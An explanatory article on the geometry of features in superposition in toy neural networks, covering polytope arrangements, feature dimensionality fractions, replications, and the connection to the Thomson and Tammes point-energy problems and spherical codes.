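# Uniform polytopes and other geometric arrangements of features in superposition

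## The toy model in which the shapes appear

A neural network holds its intermediate results as vectors, lists of numbers that can be treated as points in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study what networks have learned often assume that a meaningful property of the input, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in that space, and they call such a property a feature. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, yet networks seem to represent many more features than that. They can do so only if some of the features' directions are not at right angles, which is called superposition.

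Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained very small networks on artificial data to produce superposition under controlled conditions (*Toy Models of Superposition*, September 2022). When the features were rare and all alike, their directions settled at the corners of symmetrical figures: opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (two parallel squares, one twisted 45 degrees against the other). Many of these figures are uniform polytopes. The team suspected that the pattern was at least partly a peculiarity of its small model. Later work has explained much of the geometry and found conditions under which it breaks down.

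*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show the difficulty that any such arrangement has to deal with. Suppose a colour consists of amounts of red, green and blue, and we have only two dimensions to record it. We can assign the primaries three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and record a colour as the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its amount. Then a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three primaries cancel out. If at most two primaries ever appear together, however, each point stands for a single colour. Superposition depends on this kind of sparsity, in which most features are absent most of the time.

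### The network and its data

The input to the toy model is a vector x with n entries, and each entry x_i is one feature. In a real network a feature would be some property of a text or an image. Here it is just a coordinate, so the experimenter knows in advance what the features are. The network first squeezes x into a hidden vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

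h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Its column W_i is the feature vector of feature i, and h is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, and b is a list of n adjustable constants called biases. The network uses the same W to store features and to read them back, so it reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. Elhage and colleagues chose this partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction belongs to a feature.

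They drew the data at random. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a feature is active (non-zero) is therefore 1−S, the activation density. Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i, which sets how much an error on that feature adds to the loss. The formula has no term that specifies triangles or pentagons.

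Later work has varied this setup. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) lets active values range from 0 to 2, makes all features equally important and uses up to 10,000 of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only the values 0 and 1, and judge the output by whether the right entries are non-zero, a criterion that is easier to prove theorems about than squared error.

Without the ReLU at the end, the model is linear, and the best it can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest. Elhage and colleagues checked this with 20 features of steadily decreasing importance in five dimensions. The linear model kept five features at every sparsity. The ReLU model also kept five when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser it began to store more, at first in antipodal pairs, where two feature vectors point in opposite directions.

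### Why a stored set of features is a shape

Written out for a single feature, the output is

x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal, which is the feature's own value times the squared length of its vector. The sum is the interference, to which every other active feature j contributes its value times the inner product W_i·W_j. This product is positive when the angle between the two vectors is acute, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle is obtuse. The output depends on W only through these squared lengths and inner products, which are the entries of the n-by-n Gram matrix WᵀW, with the squared lengths on the diagonal and the inner products elsewhere.

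Rotating the hidden space replaces every W_i with RW_i, where R is a rotation matrix. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW, so the output for every input stays the same, and so does the loss. The same is true of reflections. Conversely, *Frame potentials and the geometry of frames* (2014) includes the proposition that two sets of vectors spanning the same space have identical Gram matrices only if a rotation or reflection carries one set onto the other. The Gram matrix WᵀW therefore determines the arrangement of the feature vectors up to rotation and reflection. Moving the arrangement away from the origin, however, would change the inner products.

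In this sense, a set of stored features is a shape. Elhage and colleagues observe that the ways of putting three features in superposition in a plane correspond exactly to triangles. Training therefore amounts to searching among shapes.

Rotating feature vectors can make a hidden coordinate respond to several features without creating superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features stored along the two axes of a plane and then rotated by 45 degrees. Each coordinate now responds to both features, but the vectors are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other. Under the survey's definition, adopted from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), superposition requires both overlapping vectors and a decoder that can still recover the features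 to within a stated error.

### The sign of interference and the work of the bias

In the earlier example of three unit vectors at 120 degrees, each pair has inner product −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t > 0, the three readouts before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A linear model would output the two negative numbers, which would add to its loss. The ReLU sets both to zero, so the reconstruction is exact for any such t. Negative interference therefore adds no loss as long as only one feature is active.

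How often that condition holds depends on the sparsity. With five features and an activation density of 0.05, about 77 per cent of inputs are entirely zero, 20 per cent have one active feature and only 2 per cent have more. The rare feature therefore does most of its work alone, and an arrangement that handles lone features perfectly has already removed most of the possible error. (Elhage and colleagues turned this observation into an energy function for points on a sphere, which resembles the Thomson problem of physics.)

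Positive interference is harder to remove. Among any five directions in a plane, at least two are 72 degrees apart or less, so at least one pair has a positive inner product. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbours have inner product 0.31 and all other pairs have −0.81. If one feature is active with value 1, the readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero but leaves two false signals of 0.31.

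A bias of −0.31 on every feature brings those two to zero after the ReLU, but it also lowers the true signal from 1 to 0.69. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that rescaling can fix this, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Scaling W by √α and b by α, with α about 1.45, brings the signal back to 1. The same procedure can handle several active features at once when there are more dimensions to spread them over. In one of their illustrations, 50 features share 25 dimensions and six of them are active. A bias of −6/7 sets every inactive feature to zero, and multiplying by 7/3 brings the six active ones back to roughly 1.

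This repair has almost no downside for on/off features, but it distorts features that can take any value between 0 and 1. With the pentagon's bias and scaling, a feature of value 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out at 0. A more negative bias removes more false signal but distorts more true signal, so an intermediate bias works best. Elhage and colleagues found a slight negative bias in the trained pentagons, with feature vectors lengthened to compensate.

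The bias also sets the output for features the network does not store. If a feature's vector has length zero, its output is the constant ReLU(b_i), and the best value for that constant is the feature's average.

This account treats interference as noise, which is fair when features occur independently, as they do in the original model unless the experimenter specifies otherwise. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help when features do not occur independently. In their model of words in text, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", and the addition is usually correct because the two words tend to occur together.

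### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is simple enough to work out by hand when n = 2 and m = 1. Shi and colleagues use two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and one hidden number. The model can store the first feature and ignore the second, with W = [1, 0], or it can use the antipodal code W = [1, −1]. The antipodal code gives h = x₁ − x₂, which puts the first feature on the positive half of the line and the second on the negative half. The decoder is (ReLU(h), ReLU(−h)), with no bias.

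| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1−p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1−p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1−p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The antipodal code fails only when both features are on, so its expected error is 2p². The code that drops the second feature has an error of 1 whenever that feature is on, so its expected error is p. The antipodal code therefore has the lower expected error when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. At p = 0.05, its expected error is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the code that drops a feature.

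No decoder can fix the failure in the last row. When both features are on, they cancel and the hidden number is 0, the same as when both are off. The triangle has the same problem when all three of its features are equally active. Sparsity makes such collisions rare.

The threshold of 1/2 slightly overstates the advantage of the antipodal code, because the baseline can do better than answer zero for the feature it dropped. If it answers with the average value p, its error falls to p − p², which is also what the formula of Guo and colleagues for unrepresented features gives in this case. Sharing with the same antipodal code then has the lower error only below p = 1/3. The break-even point also depends on the values the features take. In the original data, active features take values spread evenly between 0 and 1. When both are active, the reconstruction of each is too low by the smaller of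 the two values, and the expected error is p²/3. Dropping a feature and answering with its average gives an error of p/3 − p²/4, so sharing is better up to p = 4/7. In each version, the error from sharing falls with the square of p and the error from dropping falls roughly in proportion to p, so sharing is always better once features are rare enough.

This would not work with a linear decoder. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of h explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however small p is, while the ReLU decoder explains a share that approaches 100% as p shrinks.

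### Polytopes and uniform polytopes

A polytope is a polygon, a polyhedron or their counterpart in any number of dimensions. The simplest one is a pair of opposite points on a line. *Tessellations* (Dimitrov, 2023) gives the standard definition of a convex polytope as the convex hull of finitely many points, meaning the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. In the toy model, the points are the tips of the feature vectors. The network stores only those points, and the edges and faces are drawn to make the shape easier to see.

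A polytope is uniform if its facets (the pieces one dimension lower that bound it) are uniform and its symmetries can carry any corner to any other. Among polygons, only the regular ones count as uniform. The square qualifies, since a quarter-turn moves each corner to the next. As an arrangement of features, it consists of two antipodal pairs (features pointing in opposite directions) at right angles to each other. The regular tetrahedron is also uniform, and the unit vectors from its centre to any two of its four corners have inner product −1/3.

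The triangular bipyramid does not qualify. It has five corners, three forming a triangle around the middle and one pole on either side, like two tetrahedra glued together at a face. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, write out this arrangement of five features in three dimensions as a matrix whose columns are the feature vectors:

| | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | W₄ | W₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
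| first coordinate | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| second coordinate | √3/2 | −√3/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| third coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first three columns are the triangle and the last two are the poles. A triangle corner has inner products −1/2, −1/2, 0 and 0 with the other four features, whereas a pole has −1, 0, 0 and 0. Rotations and reflections preserve inner products, so no symmetry can move a pole onto a triangle corner. No overlap is positive, so the ReLU recovers any single active feature perfectly, as it does for the tetrahedron. When two features are active at once, a pole feature can be weakened only by the opposite pole, which can cancel it completely. A triangle feature can be weakened by either of the other two corners, by half of the interfering feature's value. Although the five features play identical roles in the data, feature dimensionality, which measures how much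 of a dimension each feature gets, therefore takes one value for the poles and another for the triangle.

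## Feature dimensionality and the fractions that appear

In the triangular bipyramid, a pole overlaps with one other feature and a triangle corner with two. Elhage and colleagues turned such differences into a number for each feature, its dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is the feature vector W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features j, including i itself. The numerator is the squared length of W_i, which measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator adds up the squared projections of all the feature vectors on the direction of feature i, so it roughly counts the features that share this direction. If no other vector overlaps with W_i, only the feature's own term contributes to the sum, so D_i is 1 and the feature has a whole dimension to itself. Every overlap makes the denominator larger and D_i smaller. In the bipyramid,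 a pole has dimensionality 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and a triangle corner has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the same quantity under the name "capacity". Most of them worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They write it as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

which, as Shi and colleagues show, is what results from multiplying the numerator and denominator of D_i by ‖W_i‖². This version uses only entries of the Gram matrix: the square of a diagonal entry, divided by the sum of the squares in its row. D_i is therefore the same after any rotation of the hidden space. It is also the same after all the vectors grow or shrink by a common factor.

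For a vector of length zero, the formula gives 0/0. Scherlis and colleagues set the value to 0 because D_i approaches 0 as a vector shrinks along almost any direction. The exception is a direction orthogonal to all the other feature vectors. A vector of length 0.01 in that direction has dimensionality 1 even though the network barely stores the feature, so dimensionality alone doesn't show how strongly a feature is stored.

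Scherlis and colleagues also give D_i a statistical meaning. If the features are independent and have equal variance, D_i is the squared correlation between x_i and the readout of feature i before the bias and the ReLU, which is the share of the readout's variance that comes from the feature itself. For an antipodal pair, the readout of the first feature is x₁ − x₂, so half of its variance comes from x₁. This is the same half that limits a linear decoder in the example of two features in one dimension. D_i does not account for the ReLU, and Shi and colleagues caution that it does not determine a decoder or the accuracy of the reconstruction.

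### Five shapes by hand

For unit vectors, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 plus the sum of the squared inner products with the other features. Any two corners of a regular tetrahedron have inner product −1/3, so the denominator is 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 and the dimensionality is 3/4. In a regular pentagon, the squared inner products are 0.0955 for each of the two neighbours and 0.6545 for each of the other two corners, so the denominator is 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 2.5 and the dimensionality is 2/5.

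The square antiprism takes more work, because its squares can be nearer to each other or farther apart. Let all eight corners lie on the unit sphere, four at height h above the centre and four at height −h, each at distance r from the vertical axis, so that r² + h² = 1. A corner of the upper square then has these inner products with the others:

- h² with its two neighbours in the same square
- h² − r² with the opposite corner of the same square
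- r²/√2 − h² with the two nearer corners of the lower square
- −r²/√2 − h² with the two farther corners of the lower square

The denominator is 4 − 8h² + 12h⁴. Its minimum is 8/3, at h² = 1/3, which gives a dimensionality of 3/8.

| Shape | Features k | Dimensions d | Inner products with the other features | Denominator | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 (two) | 3/2 | 2/3 |
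| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 (three) | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (two), −0.81 (two) | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism, h² = 1/3 | 8 | 3 | 0.33 (two), −0.33, 0.14 (two), −0.80 (two) | 8/3 | 3/8 |

In every row the denominator is k/d, so D_i = d/k. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared projections of a vector on d perpendicular directions add up to its squared length. For k vectors of length ℓ, the total over all d directions is kℓ². If the vectors fill the space evenly, meaning that their squared projections have the same sum on every direction, that sum is kℓ²/d. This is the denominator of D_i, and the numerator is ℓ², so D_i = d/k. Ivanov and colleagues prove the rule for unit vectors and use it to list the shapes in the table.

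A square antiprism is a uniform polytope only if all its edges have the same length, which makes h² about 0.26. The eight vectors then fill the space slightly unevenly, so each has dimensionality 0.366 instead of 0.375. The antiprism with dimensionality exactly 3/8 has equivalent corners, but its triangular faces are not quite equilateral.

### Different arrangements with the same fraction

Different shapes can have the same D_i. A corner of a cube has inner product 1/3 with three other corners, −1/3 with three more and −1 with the opposite one. The denominator of D_i is therefore 1 + 3/9 + 3/9 + 1 = 8/3, so the dimensionality is 3/8, the same as for the antiprism.

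A cube also consists of two parallel squares with h² = 1/3, but without the antiprism's twist. Turning a square about its axis doesn't change the sum of its squared projections on any direction, so the upper square can turn through any angle while all eight features keep dimensionality 3/8. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the cube and the antiprism share this value, and that only the antiprism appeared in the trained models.

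The cube and the antiprism differ in how much of their interference is positive. Suppose one feature is active with value 1 and there is no bias. In the cube, three false signals of 1/3 remain after the ReLU, for a squared error of 0.33. In the antiprism, two false signals of 1/3 and two of 0.14 remain, for a squared error of 0.26. All overlaps enter D_i as squares, so the negative ones, which the ReLU removes, count as much as the positive ones.

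Reversing a feature vector therefore does not change any feature's dimensionality. If one of the three vectors in a triangle is reversed, all three features still have dimensionality 2/3, but a lone active feature can now cause a false signal of half its own value. Two features with the same vector have dimensionality 1/2, like an antipodal pair, although no decoder can determine which of them is active.

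Such a pair can occur at a minimum of the loss. In a comment published with the paper of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of the AI company DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without biases. When the features were dense and both important, he found a minimum where both weights were about 1/√2, which gives each feature a dimensionality of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. A value of 1/2 is therefore good evidence of an antipodal pair only when the features are sparse or someone has checked the weights.

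### Dimensions per feature, as an average

Before defining D_i, Elhage and colleagues used a simpler measure, a single number for the whole model:

D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squares of the entries of W, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors. The squared length is about 1 for a stored feature and about 0 for a dropped one, so ‖W‖²_F is roughly the number of stored features, and D* is roughly the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature.

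D* is an average, so it can hide how the features are arranged. A tetrahedron and two pentagons in mutually orthogonal subspaces place 14 features in seven dimensions. With unit vectors, D* is 1/2, although no feature has dimensionality 1/2. Similarly, D* is 3/5 for the triangular bipyramid, but none of its five features has that dimensionality.

D* also depends on the overall scale of the weights, while D_i does not. If a pentagon's vectors are lengthened to offset a bias of −0.45, their squared lengths are about 1.45, so D* is 2/(5 × 1.45) ≈ 0.28, while each feature still has dimensionality 0.4. Guo and colleagues count stored features with a participation ratio, which does not depend on scale. It is the square of the sum of the squared lengths, divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the lengths. When k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, the ratio is k.

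### The experiment with 400 features in 30 dimensions

To see how the arrangement changes with sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained models with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. The features were independent and equally sparse, and each had importance 1. Any other shared importance would give the same best weights, because it would only multiply the loss by a constant. The exact sizes also mattered little, since adding features made no difference as long as n was much larger than m, and doubling m simply doubled the number of features the model learned.

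They first plotted D* against sparsity. The curve was "sticky" at 1 and 1/2, whereas it should fall steadily as features become rarer if the network could trade dimensions for features smoothly. A value of 1 corresponds to about 30 stored features, and 1/2 to about 60. In the weights at 1/2, they found the features in antipodal pairs, two to a dimension, and this arrangement persisted over a wide range of sparsity.

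They then calculated D_i for each feature in each model and plotted all the values on top of the curve. The points clustered at particular fractions:

- 3/4, for tetrahedra
- 2/3, for triangles
- 1/2, for antipodal pairs
- 2/5, for pentagons
- 3/8, for square antiprisms
- 0, for features the model had not learned

To identify the shapes in several models, the team used graphs as well as the fractions. In each graph, a dot represents a feature, and the line between two dots is weighted by the absolute value of the inner product of their vectors. Features at right angles have no line between them, so a pentagon appears as a group of five linked dots with no connection to the rest. Because the weights are absolute values, the graph does not show whether an overlap is positive or negative.

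These numbers also explain the large group at 0. If a single shape filled all 30 dimensions, the model would store 40 features as tetrahedra, 45 as triangles, 60 as antipodal pairs, 75 as pentagons or 80 as square antiprisms. Even in the last case, 320 of the 400 features would have no vector. The features are alike in the data, so the division into stored and dropped features has to arise in training. Guo and colleagues found the same division with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, some features had vectors with lengths of order 1 and the others had vectors of almost zero length. In sufficiently wide models, every feature had a vector of appreciable length, so a group at 0 is not inevitable.

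Some plausible fractions, such as 3/5, have no cluster. A triangular bipyramid has five features in three dimensions, but its triangle and its poles lie in separate subspaces, so the triangle's features have dimensionality 2/3 and the poles have 1/2. Elhage and colleagues also observed that the dimensionalities seemed to add up to the number of hidden dimensions when the features were packed efficiently, which follows from a theorem about how vectors fill a space.

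### Why no feature appears at 1

The D* curve has a plateau at 1, but the plot of single features has no line at 1, as it would if 30 features each had their own dimension. Elhage and colleagues attribute the missing line to the dense regime, in which a feature's own axis is no different from any other direction in input space.

When every feature is always active, each input entry is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2. The bias can supply the mean, so the weights need only reproduce the deviations from it. With 30 dimensions for 400 features, the reconstructed deviations are small and the outputs stay near 1/2, so the ReLU cuts off almost nothing and the model is effectively linear. It can reproduce the deviations exactly within a 30-dimensional subspace of the 400-dimensional input space, but loses the rest. Each feature has variance 1/12, so the loss is (400 − 30)/12,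 or about 30.8, whichever subspace the model keeps.

The model can reach this loss by storing 30 features and dropping the other 370, or in infinitely many other ways by storing 30 mixtures of all the features. In every case the squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to 30, so D* is 1. The squared projections of the feature vectors on any unit direction of the hidden space add up to 1, so D_i is the squared length of feature i's vector. The average D_i is 30/400, or 0.075.

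Unequal importance removes this freedom. In the experiment with 20 features of decreasing importance, the dense models stored five features, each in its own dimension and so with a dimensionality of 1. The missing line therefore results from making all the features alike.

### Replications and a model without the fractions

Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and several had repeated parts of the work with their own code, written from an early draft of the article. Three of the comments concern the geometry:

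- Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the plot for uniform superposition, along with the earlier experiments on when superposition occurs.
- Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots similar to those for feature dimensionality and reported that the results were "surprisingly easy to replicate".
- Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute trained very small models and obtained plots consistent with the same picture.

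These replications make it unlikely that the fractions came from an error in the original code. But everyone used the same kind of model, so the replications don't show whether other networks behave this way. Elhage and colleagues had the same doubt and wrote that the structure seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true".

The clusters are not always equally sharp, even within the toy model. In a later note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the original team, reported that the shapes were often cleaner when more features were available for the same number of dimensions, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seemed to help. They called the excess of features "pressure" and said the effect needed more investigation.

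A much larger set of runs supports the accounting behind the fractions. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512, 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, and two random starts for each combination. In nearly all of the models, the dimensionalities added up to approximately m, with slightly larger deviations at high sparsity. This is weaker evidence for the particular fractions listed in 2022, because many different sets of fractions have the same total.

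The best reason to take the authors' doubt seriously comes from a model with a different task. Scherlis and colleagues trained a network to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. It forms m linear combinations of the features, squares them and adds them up. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the part of the expected loss that comes from interference is

2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

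Overlaps enter this loss only as squares, as in D_i, so positive and negative overlaps of the same size contribute equally. If the features are equally important and sparse enough, the best solution gives each one a dimensionality of m/n. They are sparse enough when their kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance comes from rare large values, exceeds 3. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, each feature would have dimensionality 0.075. This value changes smoothly with the number of features, and the model drops none of them.

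Scherlis and colleagues also compared the two models with six features in three or five dimensions. They varied the sparsity and the importance of one feature, and repeated the comparison with three activation functions. In their own model, the dimensionality of that feature changed steadily from 0 to 1 within the region of superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' model, it stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the feature was half of an antipodal pair.

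The preference for particular fractions therefore depends on the loss as well as on fitting many sparse features into few dimensions. In the model with squares, a cube and a square antiprism of unit vectors have exactly the same interference. In the ReLU model with one active feature and no bias, the antiprism has less, because only positive overlaps add to the loss.

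## The Thomson problem and spherical codes

Eight equal electric charges that can move only on the surface of a sphere have their lowest energy at the corners of a square antiprism, not of a cube. The physicist J. J. Thomson raised the general problem in 1904, in connection with an early model of the atom. For N charges at points x_1, …, x_N on a sphere of radius 1, the Thomson problem asks for the arrangement with the smallest total energy

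E = Σ_{i<j} 1/‖x_i − x_j‖

in which each pair contributes one divided by its distance. Elhage and colleagues noticed that several shapes in their trained models solve this problem. They traced the likeness to the loss function, part of which turns into an energy of the same kind if the lengths of the feature vectors and the biases are held fixed.

### Solutions for two to eight charges

| N | Lowest-energy arrangement | Energy | Proof |
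|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Antipodal pair | 0.500 | By hand |
| 3 | Equilateral triangle on the equator | 1.732 | By hand |
| 4 | Regular tetrahedron | 3.674 | By hand |
| 5 | Triangular bipyramid | 6.475 | Computer-assisted, 2010 |
| 6 | Regular octahedron | 9.985 | By hand |
| 7 | Pentagonal bipyramid | 14.453 | Computer-assisted, 2026 |
| 8 | Square antiprism | 19.675 | Computer-assisted, 2026 |

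Numerical searches found these arrangements long before anyone had proved them all optimal. A proof must rule out any better arrangement, which a search could miss. The proofs for two and three charges are easy. In *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, Cohn and Kumar (2006) credit the proofs for four and six to V. A. Yudin, who used spherical harmonics (the sphere's counterpart of sine waves) to find lower bounds on the energy and showed that the tetrahedron and octahedron attain them.

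Such methods had not solved the case of five charges. Schwartz (2010), in *The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem*, solved it with a computer search that covers every arrangement. Five points on a sphere have ten coordinates, and rotations account for three of them, so the arrangements form a seven-dimensional space. Schwartz first showed that no two points of a best arrangement can be within a distance of 1/2 of each other, which confines the search to a bounded box. The program cuts this box into smaller boxes and tries to discard each one. It discards some because one point contributes too much energy. The other four points have at least the tetrahedron's 3.674, so in a best arrangement no single point can contribute more than 6.475 − 3.674 = 2.80. It discards others because they repeat an arrangement that it examines elsewhere. For the rest, it computes the energy at the corners of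 the box and bounds how far the energy can fall between them. If it still cannot discard a box, it divides the box again. After about six hours, only arrangements extremely close to the triangular bipyramid remained. Schwartz then showed that the energy curves upwards in every direction throughout that region, so the region contains only one minimum.

The case of seven charges was solved in 2026. In September, Hung Tran of the AI benchmarking company Vals AI obtained a proof with a team of AI agents, and it was verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson* (Shen, 2026) gave another proof in November. Shen shows that any arrangement that could match the pentagonal bipyramid's energy must lie in one explicit region. Inside that region, an arrangement's energy exceeds the bipyramid's by at least 1/4000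 of the sum of squared differences between the squared distances separating its charges and those in the bipyramid. An arrangement with equal energy must therefore have the same distances, and so the same shape.

For eight charges, *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) replaces the energy of each pair with a polynomial that never exceeds it and equals it at the antiprism's four inner products. The paper then uses constraints on the three inner products among any three points to prove that no eight points have less polynomial energy than the antiprism. The main ideas came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and Lean checked the whole proof, including the computer-assisted part.

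### The Tammes problem, spherical codes and packings

In 1930 the botanist Pieter Tammes, who was studying the pores on pollen grains, asked how to place N points on a sphere so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. The Tammes problem depends only on the smallest distance between points, unlike the Thomson problem, which depends on all the distances.

Spherical codes extend this idea to any number of dimensions. An (m, N, t) spherical code is a set of N unit vectors in m dimensions, no two of which have an inner product above t. A smaller t means wider spacing, and an optimal code has the smallest t possible for its m and N. The Tammes problem is the search for optimal codes in three dimensions. A code is also a packing of equal caps on the sphere, because caps centred on the points do not overlap if their angular radius is half the smallest angle between any two points.

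| Problem | What is given | What to optimise |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Number of points | Smallest total of 1/distance |
| Tammes | Number of points | Largest minimum distance |
| Kissing problem | Angles of at least 60° | Largest number of points |
| Sphere packing in ordinary space | Equal balls that do not overlap | Largest share of space filled |

The kissing problem takes its name from the equivalent question of how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size.

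A family of energies, in which each pair of points at distance r contributes 1/r^s, connects Thomson's problem with Tammes's. Setting s = 1 gives Thomson's problem. As s grows, the closest pairs dominate the total, and in the limit the best arrangement has the largest minimum distance, as Tammes's problem requires.

The best height of the antiprism depends on s. Let h² again be the squared height of its corners above or below the centre. Kryvonos and colleagues found the lowest energy at h² ≈ 0.314 for s = 1, which is Thomson's problem. As s grows, the best height approaches h² ≈ 0.261, where the two shortest kinds of distance are equal. This limit is the uniform antiprism, whose edges all have the same length. The solution of Thomson's problem is slightly taller and has edges of two lengths.

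### Shapes that are best for many energies

For four points, the tetrahedron has the least energy whatever the exponent. Cohn and Kumar made this property precise using energies in which each pair of points contributes f(ρ), where ρ is the squared distance between them. The function f must be completely monotonic, meaning that it never increases, its slope never decreases, and its higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. Every power law 1/r^s with s > 0 qualifies. A set of points is called universally optimal if, for every such f, no other set of the same size has less energy.

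Their main theorem gives a test. Suppose only q different inner products occur between distinct points of the set. The set is universally optimal if every polynomial of degree up to 2q − 1 has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. In an octahedron the inner products are −1 and 0, so q = 2 and the averages must agree up to degree 3, which they do. The sets that pass include:

- any number of evenly spaced points on a circle, such as the square and the pentagon
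- the simplex in any dimension, which includes the antipodal pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron
- the cross-polytope, which consists of m antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes and is the octahedron when m = 3
- the icosahedron and several large sets in higher dimensions, among them 240 points in 8 dimensions and 196,560 points in 24.

The proof for the simplex needs only that f is decreasing and convex. In a simplex with N points, every pair has the same squared distance, ρ₀ = 2 + 2/(N−1). A convex function never falls below its tangent, so replacing f with its tangent at ρ₀ cannot raise the energy of any arrangement, and it leaves the simplex's energy unchanged. The energy under the tangent depends only on the sum of all the squared distances. Counting each pair twice, this sum is 2N² − 2‖Σx_i‖², which is at most 2N². The simplex reaches this maximum because its vectors add up to zero.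 Since the tangent slopes downwards, a larger sum gives less energy, so no arrangement can have less energy than the simplex.

Four of the five shapes that Elhage and colleagues identified are on this list: the antipodal pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and the pentagon. The fifth, the square antiprism, is not, and neither are the two bipyramids. For five points, the best arrangement depends on the energy function. *The Phase Transition in 5 Point Energy Minimization* (2016) proves that the triangular bipyramid is best for power laws only up to an exponent of about 15.048. Just above that exponent, a pyramid with a square base has lower energy.

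Numerical evidence led Henry Cohn and Jeechul Woo to conjecture that the square antiprism has a weaker form of universal optimality: for every completely monotonic f, some square antiprism is optimal, with a height that depends on f. Kryvonos and colleagues proved this for all power laws, but they also constructed completely monotonic functions for which no square antiprism is optimal. *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres* reports that many optimal sets change with f, often within families described by a few parameters, and that optimal spherical codes are rarely universally optimal.

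### From the loss to an energy

Each of the n features in the toy model is active with probability 1 − S, so the expected loss splits according to how many features are active:

L = S^n L_0 + (1−S) S^{n−1} L_1 + (1−S)² S^{n−2} L_2 + …

Here L_0 is the loss on the input where every feature is zero, L_1 adds up the losses for each single active feature, L_2 does the same for each pair, and so on. With no active feature, the right output is zero, so L_0 only penalises positive biases. L_1 is the one-active loss. With all importances equal to 1, it is

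L_1 = Σ_i ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ ReLU((W_i·W_j) x + b_j)² dx

The first sum measures how badly the network reproduces the active feature i, and the second adds up the false signals that feature i causes in the other features.

Now suppose that k features have vectors of length 1, the other n − k have vectors of length 0, and every bias is 0. A stored feature comes out exactly right. A dropped feature always comes out as 0, which costs ∫x² dx = 1/3. If W_i·W_j is negative or zero, the ReLU removes the false signal. If it is positive, the cost is (W_i·W_j)² ∫x² dx, or a third of the squared overlap. Together this gives

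L_1 = (n − k)/3 + (1/3) Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)²

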